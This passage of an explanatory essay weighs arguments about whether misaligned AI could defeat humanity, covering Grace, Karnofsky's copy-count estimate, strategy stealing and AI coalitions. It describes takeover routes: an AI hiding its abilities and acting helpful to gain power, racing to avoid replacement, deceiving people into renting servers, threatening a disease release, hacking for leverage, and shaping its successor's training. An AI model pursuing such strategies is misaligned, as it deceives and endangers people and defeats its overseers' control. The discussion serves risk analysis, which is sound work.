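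People would be improving too, and an AI's advantage over them may stay small if they always have tools about as good as the best independent AI. Grace gives the example of an AI that makes art on its own. It would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. She allows that an independent AI would still do better at tasks that require very fast reactions.

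Some inventions would reveal the AI's existence. In the reading group, the commenter TRIZ-Ingenieur imagined a hedge fund secretly building an AI to take over the world. Competitors would notice the fund's trading profits, and investigators would suspect insider trading, long before the AI had learned to manipulate politicians or run a robot army. Rivals would then know what was possible, which can speed up copying.

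The size of the AI's lead also matters. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but not over rivals only slightly behind. In 2026 the leading developers were only months apart, but the tests that show this would be misleading if an AI hid its abilities.

Grace's other evidence is weaker. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elephants do not rule gnats despite being more intelligent. Neither comparison is much evidence about an AI system that can run millions of copies of itself. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that earlier work already answered her points, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI x-risk avoids them.

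### Why they might not

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made the best-known argument that AI systems could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AI systems are only about as capable as people and thinks they could still win if they all tried to take over.

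His estimate relies on training a model taking far more computation than running it. If training takes *C* operations and one copy needs *r* operations a second, the same amount of computation can run

*C* / (31.5 million × *r*)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With *C* at 10³⁰ and *r* at 10¹⁴, that is about 320 million copies. Karnofsky, using a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gets several hundred million. He puts this at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

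The real number could be much lower, because models that reason at length use far more computation per task and their developer would need much of its hardware to serve customers. Still, the estimate answers Grace's point about von Neumann, because hundreds of millions of workers are a society, not one genius. Grace herself says the outcome depends on how much thinking the AI systems do in total, but she doesn't estimate that amount. The two of them therefore disagree mainly about that amount, which nobody has measured.

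The copies could also think faster than people. If each one thinks 20 times as fast as a person, it could do ten years of work in the six months a government might spend debating a response.

A capable AI might also hide what it can do. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggests that its best plan might be to do nothing wrong, so that people trust it, put it in charge of more and more, and make it more powerful themselves. Rivals normally start copying when they see what a leader has achieved, but in this case they would see only a helpful product. Even if the AI did cause harm, investigators might blame its user, because some business customers require AI companies to delete all records of their conversations.

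However, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that if the AI waited, a newer model might replace it, and that model might not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline.

Hoarding discoveries would also be easier for an AI than for a company. Copies of an AI don't resign or talk to competitors, and they could share discoveries among themselves without publishing anything. The commenter diegocaleiro compared a superintelligence to a large island whose internal trade is invisible to outsiders. But the developer owns the servers and could read the copies' exchanges, if it has the time and can understand them.

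Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together. In the meantime, AI systems could use payment or deception to get people to rent servers for them, and the authorities might not notice because the servers would officially be human property.

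In at least one historical case, the weaker side had no time to copy anything. JoshuaFox, another commenter in the reading group, cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the defenders, and that local enemies of the empires joined the Spanish side, bringing it to far more than a few hundred people. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. The conquests are still poor evidence about technology alone, because disease helped the Spaniards and an AI could not count on similar help.

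An AI with a large enough lead might also stop rivals from catching up. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the holder of a decisive advantage could shut down all other AI programmes by threats or by force. The United States never tried to shut down rival nuclear programmes this way while it had a nuclear monopoly, but an AI might be less cautious. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage.

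Using a lead to gain dominance would be hard. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a state seeking dominance must first reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a bearable level, which requires several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. An AI that didn't care about cities would have less to lose from retaliation, but it would still need existing power stations and chip factories, at least until it could build its own.

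### Stealing the AI's strategy

In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could win by making any opening move and then following that strategy, since an extra move never hurts in Hex. Mathematicians call this argument strategy stealing.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the idea of strategy stealing to people competing with misaligned AI. The assumption is that whatever an AI does to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources and aligned AI, meaning AI that does what they want, could do something equivalent and gain about as much. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each using the AI's strategy. By symmetry, every group should end up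 with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep about 99% of the total.

The assumption is most plausible for money. If a misaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its owner. Christiano also listed many ways the assumption could fail, and thought the difficulty of alignment was the most important. People can't copy the strategy of building a very clever AI if every such AI works for itself.

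Some strategies work only for one side. An AI running on backup servers could threaten to release a disease, and people couldn't make the same threat back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions that an AI could also gain leverage by hacking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information before it bargains. Persuasion may be similarly one-sided if an AI can change people's minds more easily than they can change its aims.

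People also want to spend some of their resources on their own lives. If they spend nine tenths of their 99% that way and invest the rest, their 9.9% competes with the AI's 1%, and the AI's share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage for the AI, which is right if people spend the money only once. If they kept spending, so that their wealth grew five percentage points a year more slowly than the AI's, the AI would overtake them in about 92 years. With a gap of 50 points, it would take about nine years.

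In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and that the user might not understand the best strategies well enough to approve them. Christiano replied that the user wouldn't have to understand each step, because an aligned AI would follow instructions such as making money while keeping the user in control, as the user would interpret them after careful thought. This approach works only if the AI can judge what the user would think, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

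Even perfectly aligned AI might not be enough for good values to win out over rivals. In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for ways that good values could themselves be a handicap. Someone who cares about beauty or about preventing suffering has to spend resources on them, while a rival that wants only to grow can put everything into growth.

### Whose side other AI systems would take

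Strategy stealing requires people to have aligned AI about as capable as the misaligned AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI "godlike" powers but hardly improves everyone else's defences. He reasoned that if AI can invent far more powerful weapons, other AI should be able to invent far better vaccines and security software.

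AI-designed defences help only if the AI designing them works for people. In *AI 2027*, the best systems in the United States and China end up cooperating, so they could make poor defences or none. On LessWrong, in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that it may be acceptable for weaker AI systems to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones. Buterin's case for such defences is more convincing if there are many leading developers and their models are independent.

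Karnofsky seems to have become more hopeful that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect people from AI. In 2022 he wrote that it wouldn't help if their AI systems joined forces against people. In a 2025 interview he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the need for AI systems at different companies to coordinate. He also thought that several responsible companies could use their AI to detect and counter rogue systems. He still expected serious trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

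On one view, people should worry most about AI systems interfering with the training of other AI systems. A model that expects its developer to replace it has a reason to make its successor more like itself, and it may have the chance, because developers increasingly use AI to write training code. If it could do the same to a competitor's model, that model would no longer be an independent rival.
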